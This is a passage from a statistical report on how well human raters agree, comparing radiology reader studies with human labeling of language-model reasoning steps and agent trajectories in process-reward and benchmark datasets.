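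Dividing the total into categories then loses some of the gain. If totals follow a bell curve and a cut-off splits the cases in half, a reliability of 0.77 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56 for which half a case falls in.

### When every step must be right

A proof holds only if every step does, so a rater who marks one step incorrect has to reject the whole proof. Suppose that two raters each wrongly object to 5% of sound steps. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of these steps. But a rater accepts a sound ten-step solution only after passing all ten steps, with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the two raters agree on its verdict just 52% of the time. Agreement changes with length as follows:

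| Steps in a sound solution | Chance that a rater accepts it | Agreement on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 65% |
| 10 | 60% | 52% |
| 20 | 36% | 54% |
| 50 | 8% | 86% |

Agreement rises again for very long solutions because both raters nearly always reject them. At 50 steps, the raters agree almost as often as they do on a single step, but their shared verdict is almost always wrong. Multiplying a PRM's step scores likewise lowers its score for a long solution, because small doubts about each step accumulate.

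In practice, raters may be more careful before rejecting a whole solution than before questioning one step. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise agreement on a sound ten-step solution to 83%, but agreement on a sound 50-step solution would be back at 52%.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Suppose that step 6 of a ten-step solution is wrong. Each rater catches the error 95% of the time and objects to 5% of the sound steps. A rater accepts the solution only if they miss the error and pass the other nine steps, which happens about 3% of the time. The raters therefore agree on the verdict 94% of the time.

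The two raters agree much less often on where the solution first goes wrong. To name step 6, a rater must accept the first five steps, which has probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, and then catch the error. A rater does both 73.5% of the time, so both raters name step 6 in 54% of cases. In another 1%, they both object to the same correct step, so they agree on the location about 55% of the time.

When an error comes later, each rater has more chances to object to an earlier step. Agreement on the location would be 90% for an error in step 1 but 37% for an error in step 10. Agreement on the first error can therefore be lower in a dataset where models tend to fail late than in one where they tend to fail early, even if the raters are equally good.

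Agreement on which step is wrong is also stronger evidence of a real mistake than agreement that the solution is wrong somewhere. Both raters reject a sound ten-step solution 16% of the time, but they name the same step only 1.6% of the time. If a team counted an error only when both raters named the same step, it would discard 90% of the cases where both wrongly reject a sound solution. It would also lose about 40% of the flawed solutions that both raters had rejected. This rule works only if the raters' errors are independent, because a sound step that looks wrong to everyone would still be counted as an error.

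In a collection where half the solutions are sound and half have one error at step 6, these raters would agree on 90.5% of steps and 73% of verdicts. Kappa would also be higher for steps (0.45) than for verdicts (0.37), even though wrong steps are rare, which lowers the kappa for steps. A conclusion that depends on a long chain of judgements can be less reliable than the individual judgements, whether measured by percentage agreement or kappa.

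### When readers weigh the evidence themselves

Without a fixed rule, readers can disagree about the conclusion even if they record exactly the same features. Suppose that two readers give identical scores to a mass's margin, shape and density. One counts the margin three times as heavily as each of the others, and the other counts density three times as heavily. If the three features are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the readers' overall ratings is the sum of the products of their weights divided by the sum of the squares of one reader's weights:

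(3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (3² + 1² + 1²) = 7/11 = 0.64

In real patients, worrying features tend to occur together, which makes the choice of weights less important. If each pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the overall ratings would be 0.89.

In 1968, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer introduced a way to measure such weights. The researcher makes up cases that combine the features in many ways, asks an expert to judge each one, and calculates how much the judgement changes with each feature and with particular combinations. The three applied this method to radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that a simple weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in the radiologists' diagnoses. *Analyzing use of diagnostic signs* (Slovic, Rorer and Hoffman, 1971) describes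 how nine radiologists judged ulcers from seven signs. The researchers could trace disagreements about malignancy to differences in how each radiologist used the signs.

Slovic used the same method to study two stockbrokers, and the results show more clearly how much weights can matter. Each broker rated 128 imaginary companies on a nine-point scale, using the same 11 facts about each company. Each fact had only two possible values, such as a high or low dividend yield, so the brokers could not perceive the facts differently. One broker had recruited the other as someone with a similar approach, yet the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32. The first relied most on near-term prospects, the price-to-earnings ratio, and the quarterly trend in earnings. The second relied most on the yearly trend in earnings, the price-to-earnings ratio, and the trend in profit margins.

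The two brokers' use of the 11 facts, alone and in combination, explained about 79% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 85% in the other's. If the rest was random error and the brokers had otherwise judged alike, their ratings would have correlated at about √(0.79 × 0.85), or 0.82. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences in how they used the facts. But two brokers are a very small sample, and the facts about the imaginary companies were unrelated to each other by design, which makes differences in weighting matter more than they would for real companies.

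In real cases, raters also disagree about the features themselves. In *Descriptive features of gastric ulcers*, Moorman, Siersema and van Ginneken (1995) asked ten endoscopists (doctors who examine the stomach with a camera) to describe 12 features of ulcers in ten photographs, then rate each ulcer on a scale from possibly benign to possibly malignant. The average kappa was 0.36 for the features and 0.31 for the benign-to-malignant rating. For individual features, it ranged from 0.06 for swelling of the surrounding tissue to 0.59 for the depth of the ulcer.

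Moorman and colleagues distinguish two explanations for disagreement about malignancy. Endoscopists may describe the same ulcer differently, or they may agree on the description but have different criteria for what looks malignant. When endoscopists agreed more on how to describe a photograph, they also tended to agree more on how to interpret it, with a correlation of 0.75. The researchers take this as support for the first explanation. The support is weak, because some photographs may have been harder to judge in every respect, which would produce the same correlation even if the descriptions had no influence on the interpretations. The experiments with ready-made facts also show that different criteria alone can cause disagreement.

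The ulcer study also shows that agreement on a complete description can be much lower than agreement on a single feature. On an average feature, 84% of the endoscopists sided with the majority. Moorman and colleagues multiplied these shares across features and estimated a 15% chance that two endoscopists would give identical descriptions. But the chance that two endoscopists match on a feature is lower than the share in the majority. If 84% choose one option and 16% the other, two endoscopists match about 73% of the time, and they match on all of 12 such features only about 2% of the time. Both calculations assume that agreement on one feature is unrelated to agreement on another.

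Raters can disagree even when they use the same word. The researchers found that an "irregular" border could mean one that varied in height or one that varied in width, so two endoscopists could record the same descriptor after noticing different things. Similarly, two raters can reject a solution because of different steps.

### Does it help to break a decision into smaller ones?

Raters who weigh evidence differently might agree more if they had to answer a fixed series of simple questions. *Effects of Binary Decision Making on the Classification of Fractures* (Craig and Dirschl, 1997) tested this on X-rays of 50 broken ankles. Six doctors, from junior residents to experienced surgeons, first classified the fractures with a standard system that offered three choices at each stage. They then classified the same X-rays with a version that replaced these choices with yes-or-no questions, each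 of which they had to answer before moving on.

| Classification | Kappa with three choices | Kappa with yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fracture | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Type and group | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The smaller decisions made no real difference to agreement, even when the two least experienced doctors were left out. All six doctors used the yes-or-no version second, when they had already seen the X-rays. Practice could have given that version an advantage, though doctors who remembered their first answers may also have repeated them.

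Splitting a decision into smaller questions may not improve agreement, even if each question is easier, because raters have more chances to disagree. If two doctors agree 85% of the time on a three-way choice, they would have to agree about 92% of the time on each of two successive yes-or-no questions to match that, because 0.92² is about 0.85.

Intermediate judgements may not be easier if the difficulty is in seeing a fracture or in deciding what it implies. *Radiographic fracture assessments* reports that doctors agreed most on where the fracture lines were and least on how stable the fracture was and how much energy had caused it. This supports a distinction between seeing and inferring, because fracture lines are visible in the image, while stability and energy have to be inferred from it.

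Another approach is to have people rate the features and a computer weigh the ratings. In *Enhancing and evaluating diagnostic accuracy*, six radiologists read about 150 mammography cases in their usual way. Later they read them again, using a checklist to rate each important feature, and a program combined the ratings into a probability of cancer. The study reports that these aids improved accuracy, but it did not test agreement. A program like this would have removed the disagreement between the two stockbrokers. Like software that applies the LI-RADS table, however, it would not remove disagreement about the features themselves.

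### When an overall impression influences the features

Readers don't always record features first and draw a conclusion afterwards. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) studied chest X-rays of young children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. Three leading pediatric radiologists read 50 films twice, a week apart. Without being asked for a diagnosis, they recorded whether each of five features was present, absent or equivocal. Weighted kappa between the radiologists ranged from 0.28 to 0.48 across features.

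The researchers then looked at features that a radiologist had recorded as present or equivocal in one reading of a film and absent in the other. If the radiologists had judged each feature separately, some changes should have made a film look more like bronchiolitis and others less. Instead, most changes on the same film went in the same direction:

| Features that changed | Pairs of readings | All changes in one direction | Expected if changes were independent |
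|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 25 | 14 |
| 3 | 34 | 23 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 1 |

The radiologists may have made changes in one direction because they formed an overall impression of each film and judged doubtful features to fit it. A radiologist who was stricter in one week than in the other could also have produced such changes, but this is less likely because nearly all the patterns included shifts both toward and away from bronchiolitis for each radiologist.

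This reduces the benefit of combining features, because errors that come from one mistaken impression don't cancel out. In the earlier example, five parallel items, each with a reliability of 0.4, gave a total with a reliability of 0.77. If a reader's errors on the items were correlated at 0.5, the total's reliability would be 0.53. For this reason, Norman and colleagues consider kappas for single features an optimistic measure of how reliable the whole assessment is.

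If readers use an overall impression to settle doubtful features, their level of agreement on those features will tend to move toward their level of agreement on the impression. This also complicates the comparison between features and conclusions. It may be one reason why readers of breast and liver images agreed about as well on features as on conclusions. Their agreement on features could be higher or lower if they judged each one with no conclusion in mind.

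### When raters know the conclusion

Norman and colleagues next tested whether a patient's clinical history could change the features that radiologists reported. They gave four experts the same films with a short history attached. For 26 doubtful films, half the experts read that the child had a fever, a cough and rapid breathing, and the other half read that the X-ray was a routine check of a well child before surgery. The experts recorded about half a feature more per film when the history described illness. On doubtful films of children who were in fact healthy, they reported each feature 28% of the time on average with the history of illness and 14% of the time with the routine one. The histories influenced four first-year residents to a similar extent.

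The effect was less clear when the researchers counted only features that experts had marked as definitely present. The history made little difference on doubtful films of children who had bronchiolitis. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a history mainly biases radiologists or also helps them tell healthy children from sick ones.

A shared history can make readers agree for a reason unrelated to the film. Suppose two readers see the same history for each healthy child, half the histories suggest illness, and the readers report a feature at the rates above but otherwise at random. Their kappa would be 0.03, slightly above zero. That small increase comes from two short notes, and a reader who knows the confirmed diagnosis has a much stronger reason to see features that fit it. Norman and colleagues quote earlier research in which radiologists who had found a tumor could then see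 its beginnings in an older film that had passed as normal.

Norman and colleagues argue that radiologists normally receive accurate histories and can reasonably let them influence how they read doubtful features. A heart can look enlarged on an X-ray because the patient was turned slightly, and a radiologist who knows more about the patient can better judge whether the enlargement is real. But features read this way no longer provide independent evidence for the diagnosis, so someone who counts both the history and the features it influenced gives the history too much weight.

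Readers can also influence one another. In *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, four radiologists first marked lung nodules on CT scans separately. They then saw one another's anonymous marks and could change their own, but didn't have to reach a consensus. The first round produced 71 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 millimeters or more, and all four marked 24 of them (34%). After the second round, all four marked 27 out of 59 (46%). Most of this increase came from the drop in the number of lesions that anyone marked. If that number had stayed at 71, unanimous agreement would have risen only to 38%. Some of the withdrawn marks were probably mistakes, but the higher agreement doesn't show how many.

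For step labels, the final answer is the information most likely to have this effect. Suppose that half the steps in a collection are wrong and two raters, working independently, each judge 80% of the steps correctly. Their kappa is 0.36. Both raters then learn whether each final answer is right, and half of the answers are. On the same 30% of steps, they stop judging the step itself and label it correct if the answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. They judge the other steps as before. They now agree on all of that 30% and on 68% of the rest, so kappa rises to 0.55.

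Whether their labels become more accurate depends on how well the answer predicts the quality of a step:

| How often the answer gives the right label for these steps | Kappa | Accuracy over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raters don't use the answer | 0.36 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 83% |

Kappa is the same in the last three rows, so a researcher can't use it to tell whether raters made good use of the answer or were misled by it. The formula for balanced labels and independent errors would give an estimated rater accuracy of 87% in all three.

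In long solutions, the final answer is often a poor guide to whether a particular step is correct. If an error at step 6 makes the answer wrong, the first five steps are still sound, and a rater who uses the answer to resolve doubts about them will mark good steps as incorrect. Conversely, in a trace like the one about Sam's bread, a rater who knows that 55 is the right answer may be less inclined to check the faulty subtraction on the second line.

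## How far raters agree on the reasoning steps of language models

Published kappas for judgements about AI reasoning range from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the raters judged, how researchers matched the raters' labels and which cases the researchers kept. Many teams gave their raters the final answer or a worked solution, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

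### The first datasets

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured how often raters agreed on two sets of reasoning traces for arithmetic problems. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's trace, and marked the first major mistake. The training set came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Two raters made the same choice for 92% of these traces, and kappa was 0.915. In the test set, every trace had the right final answer, and the researchers compared only whether each rater considered the whole trace correct. Raters agreed on 87% of these traces, but kappa was 0.34.

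Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces, because a wrong answer often comes from a fairly clear mistake, whereas a faulty step in a trace with the right answer can be subtle. But percent agreement differed by only five points, and most of the fall in kappa comes from the correction for chance. Raters in the training set had to pick the same step to agree, which rarely happens by luck, and chance agreement there works out at about 6%. In the test set, chance agreement was about 80% because raters passed most traces. If it had been 6%, the test raters' 87% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86. The test traces may still have been a good deal harder, though, since the raters would probably have agreed less often if they had also needed to name the same step.

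For each of ten models, the paper also gives the three error rates described earlier (errors found by both raters, by at least one, and on average), based on 200 traces with right answers. These are enough to derive a kappa for each model, if both raters object equally often. Let *b* be the share of traces to which both object and *p* the average share. The raters agree when both object or both accept, so *Po* = 1 − 2*p* + 2*b*. By chance they would agree with probability *Pe* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Putting these into the formula for kappa gives:

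κ = (*b* − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²)

For the model trained on human-written solutions, *b* is 0.048 and *p* is 0.114, so kappa is (0.048 − 0.013) / (0.114 − 0.013), or 0.35. The kappas below are derived in this way and don't appear in the paper:

| Model | Both raters object | Average rater objects | At least one objects | Derived kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% | 0.25 |
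| Trained on final answers, with an ORM choosing among solutions | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% | 0.05 |
| Trained on human-written solutions | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 0.35 |
| Trained on final answers and an ORM's scores, with an ORM choosing | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% | 0.44 |
| Trained on human-written solutions and an ORM's scores, with an ORM choosing | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% | About 0 |
| Average of all ten models | 2.4% | 8.0% | 13.6% | 0.24 |

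Each model's kappa is a rough estimate because it is based on 200 traces. The overall kappa of 0.24 is lower than the published 0.34. The published kappa and percent agreement imply that raters objected to about 11% of traces, compared with 8% in the table, so the researchers may have calculated the published figures on a different mix of traces. Either way, the raters seldom objected to the same traces. By the table's averages, when one rater found an error in a trace, the other found one in that trace only 30% of the time.

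This matters for the paper's main result on reasoning, a fall in errors from 14.0% to 3.4% among solutions with the right answer. The 14.0% comes from earlier work on a different model. The 3.4% is an average of two raters who never objected to the same trace, so the rate would be 0% if counting only traces both objected to, and 6.8% if counting traces either objected to. The best model did better than the one trained only on human-written solutions on all three measures, so the direction of the change is not in doubt. But the raters' labels are too inconsistent to rank the best models. For the five models with average rates between 3.4% and 4.4%, at least one rater objected to about 71 of 1,000 traces, and both objected to about four.

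The raters' average objection rate may understate the improvement. Suppose that each rater catches 55% of flawed traces and wrongly objects to 3% of sound ones. If about 16% of traces are flawed, each rater objects to 11.4% and both object to 5.0%, close to the real figures for the model trained on human-written solutions. If 1.5% are flawed, each objects to 3.8% and both to 0.5%, close to the real averages for the five best models. Under these assumptions, the share of flawed traces fell about tenfold, but the average objection rate fell only threefold because most of the remaining objections were false alarms. Other assumptions would fit the data too, so this example only illustrates how a low kappa can hide a large improvement.

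### Quality control without an agreement rate

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Before the main phase, each labeler judged 30 solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. Labelers had to match the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each of ten rounds of labeling. They used the results to remove labelers whose work had become too poor and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

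These tests compare labelers with the researchers, so they set a minimum standard but don't show how often labelers agree with each other. Two labelers who barely passed and made independent mistakes would both match the researchers on about 56% of questions. Most labelers presumably did better. The released data include the quality-control labels, which the researchers left out of training, so anyone could calculate agreement on the problems that several labelers judged.

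Lightman and colleagues showed labelers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. They thought the answer would help labelers clear up their own misunderstandings. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but scored highly under their PRM, so only 14% of the solutions ended correctly, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct. In most cases, labelers therefore knew from the start that there was a mistake and only had to find it. This removes one source of disagreement, but it could also lead labelers to mark a correct step as wrong when they couldn't find the real error.

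### Near-perfect agreement on mechanical tasks

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest agreement. At least three people without specialist knowledge marked the first logical error in each of 1,200 traces from four tasks, including multistep arithmetic and alphabetizing words. For each task, 85% of the traces had a wrong answer. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998. Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them would be unambiguous. In one trace, for example, the model sorts four words and leaves one out.

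High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. Alpha for the arithmetic task was 0.984. Of the 300 traces, 255 had a wrong answer, but the majority of raters found a mistake in only 238, so they found none in at least 17 traces with wrong answers. A program graded the answers by exact match, so some of the 17 may have been right but in the wrong format. The others must contain mistakes that most raters missed.

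### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

More recent datasets go beyond mathematics and simple puzzles. For *GRACE*, raters decided whether each step of a trace was faithful to a given text, meaning that everything in the step was stated in the text or followed logically from it. Kappa was 0.82 for this decision and 0.75 for the type of error. The team had selected traces on which three AI judges disagreed, so people can agree about steps even when models don't.

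Between 29% and 49% of the steps in these traces were unfaithful, depending on the source of the questions, and such a high rate tends to raise kappa. If the raters had been just as accurate but only 8% of steps had been unfaithful, kappa would have been about 0.6, assuming that raters made mistakes independently and were equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful steps. Of the traces with an unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a rater who trusted the final answer would have missed many of the unfaithful steps.

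*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains labels for 8,509 steps by AI agents that searched for information, used software tools and dealt with simulated customers. Two raters with computer science degrees labeled each step correct, neutral or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). A neutral step is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Only about 5% of the final labels are neutral, so the raters could have disagreed about nearly every neutral step and still reached this level of agreement.

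In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three raters to find the first wrong step, if any, in solutions to scientific and logical reasoning problems. All three agreed on 76.4% of the 3,595 solutions in the final dataset. This share ranged from 72% for mixed logic problems to 92% for inductive reasoning across the nine subject areas. The areas are almost equal in size and average 81%, so the overall figure of 76.4% may be a mistake. About half of the solutions contain no error. A rough calculation from either 76.4% or 81%, averaging over pairs of raters, gives a kappa of about 0.8.

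Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, studied labels that describe what a step does without judging whether it is right, which makes them more like a radiologist's descriptors than the other labels are. Two doctoral students gave each of 775 steps one or two labels from a list of 15, such as "retrieval", "comparison" or "backtracking". Kappa was 0.508, within the usual range for descriptors in breast imaging, when a match required exactly the same labels. It was 0.832 when one rater's labels only had to include all of the other's.

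Wang and colleagues defend the lenient rule by arguing that raters may describe the same step in different detail. One rater usually chose a single main label, so the strict rule counted a disagreement whenever the other rater added a second one. The lenient kappa is probably a little too high, because it implies that raters would match by chance only about 1% of the time. A quarter of the labels in the training data are "retrieval", and two raters who each picked one label at random in the same proportions as that data would match about 13% of the time. With that correction, kappa would be 0.81, and the lenient rule makes chance matches even more likely.

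| Source | Raters per item | What they judged | Help | Exclusions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training | 2 for a fifth of problems | First major mistake | Reference solution | Four raters, ambiguous problems | 92%, kappa 0.915 |
| Uesato and colleagues, test | 2 | Whether the whole trace is correct | Reference solution | Traces with wrong answers | 87%, kappa 0.34 |
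| Lightman and colleagues | Several on test problems | Steps up to the first wrong one: positive, neutral or negative | Final answer | Labelers who failed checks | At least 75% with the researchers, to qualify |
| Tyen and colleagues | 3 or more | First logical error | Written guidelines | Tasks with ambiguous mistakes | Alpha 0.979–0.998 |
| *GRACE* | 2 | Whether each step is faithful, and type of error | Source text | Unsuitable traces | Kappa 0.82 and 0.75 |
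| Fan and colleagues | 2 | Each step: correct, neutral or incorrect | Official solutions, labels from three models | Raters who failed a test | 89.1%, kappa 0.767 |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 | First wrong step | One another's labels and reasons, after a disagreement | About 15% of solutions | All three agree on 76.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | What each step does | List of 15 labels | Very short and very long traces | Kappa 0.508 strict, 0.832 lenient |

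### How the labeling rule affects agreement

Several of these teams used a first-error rule, where raters mark the first wrong step and judge nothing after it. Tyen and colleagues explain that a later step can follow logically from an earlier mistake, so it is unclear whether to call the later step wrong. The rule should raise agreement because raters don't have to judge these doubtful cases. But it also means that two raters who mark nearby steps count as disagreeing completely about where the error is.

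Fan and colleagues used an error-propagation rule instead. After a mistake, raters label every step that depends on it incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. Suppose that one rater thinks a ten-step trace first goes wrong at step 4 and another thinks it goes wrong at step 5, and that all later steps depend on the error. Their agreement depends on what the researchers compare:

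| What the researchers compare | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the trace contains an error | 100% |
| The position of the first error | 0% |
| The steps that both raters judged before stopping | 75% |
| All ten steps, with later steps counted as incorrect | 90% |

The error-propagation rule can also lower agreement. If the second rater had found no error, a single difference of opinion would have made the two disagree on seven of the ten steps. Labels within a trace are therefore not independent, and the 8,509 steps in *AgentProcessBench* are weaker evidence about agreement than 8,509 separate judgements would be. Its number of trajectories (an agent's traces, including its actions and their results), which is 1,000, is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

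How a trace is divided into steps also affects how far raters agree. Some models write one short line per step, while others put several inferences in a paragraph. Sun and colleagues found that uneven steps made it hard to set a common standard for raters, so they had a language model insert new breaks to make the steps more alike. Two raters who object to the same inference can only agree on its position if it clearly belongs to one step.

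### Solutions, model labels and second thoughts

Fan and colleagues gave their raters more help than the other teams did. In pilot studies, raters had been less consistent on tasks with complex tools, so the team gave them official solutions, along with labels from three leading AI models, and told them to check every step themselves. The final human labels matched the models' labels only 67% to 72% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the raters judged independently.

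This rules out wholesale copying, but raters may still have relied on the models when they were unsure. Suppose that raters adopted the models' majority label for 30% of steps and judged the rest alone. If each model matched the majority label on 85% of the first group and the raters' labels on 65% of the second, it would match the raters on 71% of all steps, which is within the reported range. The two raters would have agreed on that 30% of steps because they had read the same suggestions. A better test would be to have some raters label the same traces without seeing the models' labels.

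When the three raters in *LSR-Ben* disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and could change their own label or argue against the others. If they still disagreed, they read the replies and decided again. Sun and colleagues appear to have measured the published agreement after these two rounds, because they cite it as evidence that the procedure worked. Some of the changes probably corrected mistakes, as with the radiologists who saw one another's marks on lung scans. But the final figure doesn't show how often a new rater, working alone, would choose the same step.

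### What discarding does to the figures

Researchers have good reasons to remove bad labels, but doing so raises the measured agreement. Uesato and colleagues discarded four raters who had agreed with others less than 75% of the time, then calculated the 92% agreement from the same set of repeated problems. They expect only a small upward bias, because most raters were either clearly consistent or clearly inconsistent. That split helps to justify their choice of whom to remove, but the 92% still describes only the raters they kept. If the four accounted for about 21% of the comparisons, as they did of the training labels, including them would lower agreement to 88% at most.

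Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of solutions, mainly because the three raters still chose three different labels after the cross-checks or because raters found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. All three raters agreed on 76% of the solutions that were kept. If all the discarded solutions were of the first kind, full agreement across the original collection would be about 65%. If they were all of the second kind, and the raters were unanimous about them, it would be about 80%. The true figure is probably between the two.

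These exclusions also affect what a benchmark can show about errors that raters share. If raters find no mistake in a solution but its final answer is wrong, they have overlooked something, as happened in at least some of the 17 arithmetic traces that Tyen and colleagues kept. Removing such cases makes the remaining labels more accurate. But if raters overlook a mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer, the final answer does not expose the mistake and the solution stays in the dataset.

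Raters in *GRACE* decided whether a trace suited the task before they labeled it, which probably removed some ambiguous cases. The resulting kappa of 0.82 measures agreement among raters who had a suitable trace, training in the categories, and a text to check each claim against. Someone supervising an AI agent in ordinary use can't count on having any of these.

### The same people judging reasons and answers

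Very few studies compare how far raters agree on reasons with how far they agree on conclusions they also have to judge. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested AI models on questions about what characters in a story know, believe, feel or intend. A language model had written a reason for each possible answer, including plausible but mistaken reasons for wrong answers. Three postgraduate coauthors, serving as raters, first answered a question without seeing the reference answer and then judged the reasons. Their judgements included whether the story supported a reason and whether the reason, if true, would support its answer.

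*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents respond to risky requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but the computer turns out to be running an intensive care monitor. Three raters judged how well the agent's written reasoning recognized the danger, what type of action it took (such as carrying out the request or asking for confirmation) and whether that action was safe.

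| Source | Judgement | Options | Raters | Items | Percent agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Does the story support the reason? | 4 | 2 | 374 | 86% | 0.77 |
| Chung and colleagues | Does the reason support its answer? | 3 | 2 | 374 | 95% | 0.83 |
| Chung and colleagues | Which answer is right? | Varies by question | 3 | 270 | 82% | 0.75 |
| Shang and colleagues | How far does the reasoning recognize the risk? | 4 | 3 | 82 | 64% | 0.51 |
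| Shang and colleagues | What type of action is it? | 6 | 3 | 77 | 78% | 0.73 |
| Shang and colleagues | Is the action safe? | 2 | 3 | 84 | 89% | 0.76 |

In *Jev-ToM*, the raters agreed at least as well on reasons (kappa 0.77) as on answers (0.75). The difference is too small to matter, especially since the two figures are based on different numbers of raters, different numbers of options and different versions of kappa. The 374 reasons also come from only 90 questions, while the answers come from 270.

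The raters' own answers may have influenced their judgements of the reasons. A rater who has just decided that a character feels jealous will more readily accept a reason for that answer than one for another. Two raters could then agree on several reasons because they chose the same answer, much as radiologists seem to judge doubtful features to fit an overall impression. But raters didn't always reject the reasons for other answers. On 75 of the 90 questions, all three raters endorsed the reason for the reference answer, but on 30, at least one rater endorsed a reason for a different answer.

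Raters in *AURA-Eval* agreed less on the reasoning (0.51) than on the action (0.76). The two judgements used different examples, but with about 80 in each set, the gap is unlikely to be chance. The number of options doesn't explain it, because raters had more options for the action (six types) than for risk recognition (four levels).

The rating levels may explain more of the gap. An agent can fail to notice the risk, mention it as a plain fact, treat it as a concern or spell out what could go wrong. If the agent in the example writes that the computer runs a hospital monitor, raters have to decide whether it was describing the computer or expressing concern. The published figures fit a version of alpha that counts any two different levels as full disagreement, even adjacent ones. A weighted version, or asking raters only whether the agent recognized the risk, might have narrowed the gap.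 Shang and colleagues consider reasoning more subjective to judge than actions and base their main conclusions on the actions.

Raters in *Jev-ToM* could check a short reason against a story, while raters in *AURA-Eval* had to judge how much an agent had understood from the way it wrote. The *Jev-ToM* task is closer to labeling a step correct or incorrect, so its results are probably the better guide to agreement on step labels, even though its reasons are not steps in a longer trace.

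### Verdicts on whole trajectories

A program can't always check whether an AI agent has completed a task, so people sometimes have to judge the outcome as well. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three raters each reviewed the complete record of every run, in which an agent took up to 100 steps on a computer or phone. They judged whether the agent had succeeded, scored successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the task, and recorded which kinds of error had caused each failure. They had to count even a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it on the device. When the three disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded, two senior reviewers examined the record together and decided.

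The final dataset has 1,019 trajectories. From these, the team built a harder set of 284, most of which had split the raters. The raters therefore split two to one on more than 142 trajectories, or 14% of the dataset. In such a split, two of the three pairs of raters disagree, so average agreement between pairs was at most 91%. Since 43% of trajectories were successes, kappa for the verdict was at most about 0.81. If all 284 harder trajectories had split the raters, kappa would have been at most 0.62.

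This range includes the kappa of 0.77 for individual steps in *AgentProcessBench*, although the raters and tasks were different, and the raters of steps had official solutions and models' labels to help them. These figures don't show that people agree more often on whole trajectories than on individual steps, even though giving one verdict may seem simpler than labeling a series of steps.

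## An estimate of the ceiling for step labels from radiology

If raters judge reasoning steps about as reliably as radiologists judge features in a scan, the radiology kappas give a noise ceiling for step labels. Descriptor kappas in the mammography study by Berg and colleagues ran from 0.28 to 0.75, which gives a low and a high value for the ceiling. A middle value of 0.48 is near the center of the range in most of the breast studies.

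If the labels are balanced and the raters' errors are independent, the formula (1 + √κ) / 2 converts these kappas to one rater's accuracy, which is also the ceiling.

| Kappa | Two raters agree | One rater is right | A majority of three is right | One rater is right, if a tenth of cases have the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 64% | 76% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.48 | 74% | 85% | 94% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 93% | 99% | 97% |

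The last column drops the assumption of balance. The prevalence effect makes the third column too pessimistic for descriptors that radiologists rarely use.

The conversion is also approximate for descriptors with several options. With *k* equally common options, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, accuracy is 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)√κ. Elverici and colleagues found a kappa of 0.33 for the margin of a mass on ultrasound, which has five options. This formula gives 66% accuracy in choosing the exact term, while the two-option formula gives 79%. But raters of steps usually have only two or three labels. In the study where readers only had to say whether the margin was sharp, kappa was 0.67, which corresponds to 91% under the two-option formula. The low estimate in the table may therefore be ten points or more below what the same experts would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

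### Ceilings from step labels themselves

Studies of step labels allow a more direct estimate. If raters are equally accurate on good and bad steps, their accuracy is (1 + √(2*Po* − 1)) / 2, where *Po* is percent agreement. The formula holds for any mix of the two.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the closest equivalent to a radiology reader study. The researchers used language models to insert errors into medical explanations, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check. Two practicing physicians independently labeled the steps in 1,000 of the altered explanations. They agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps (kappa 0.69), which implies that each was right about 92% of the time.

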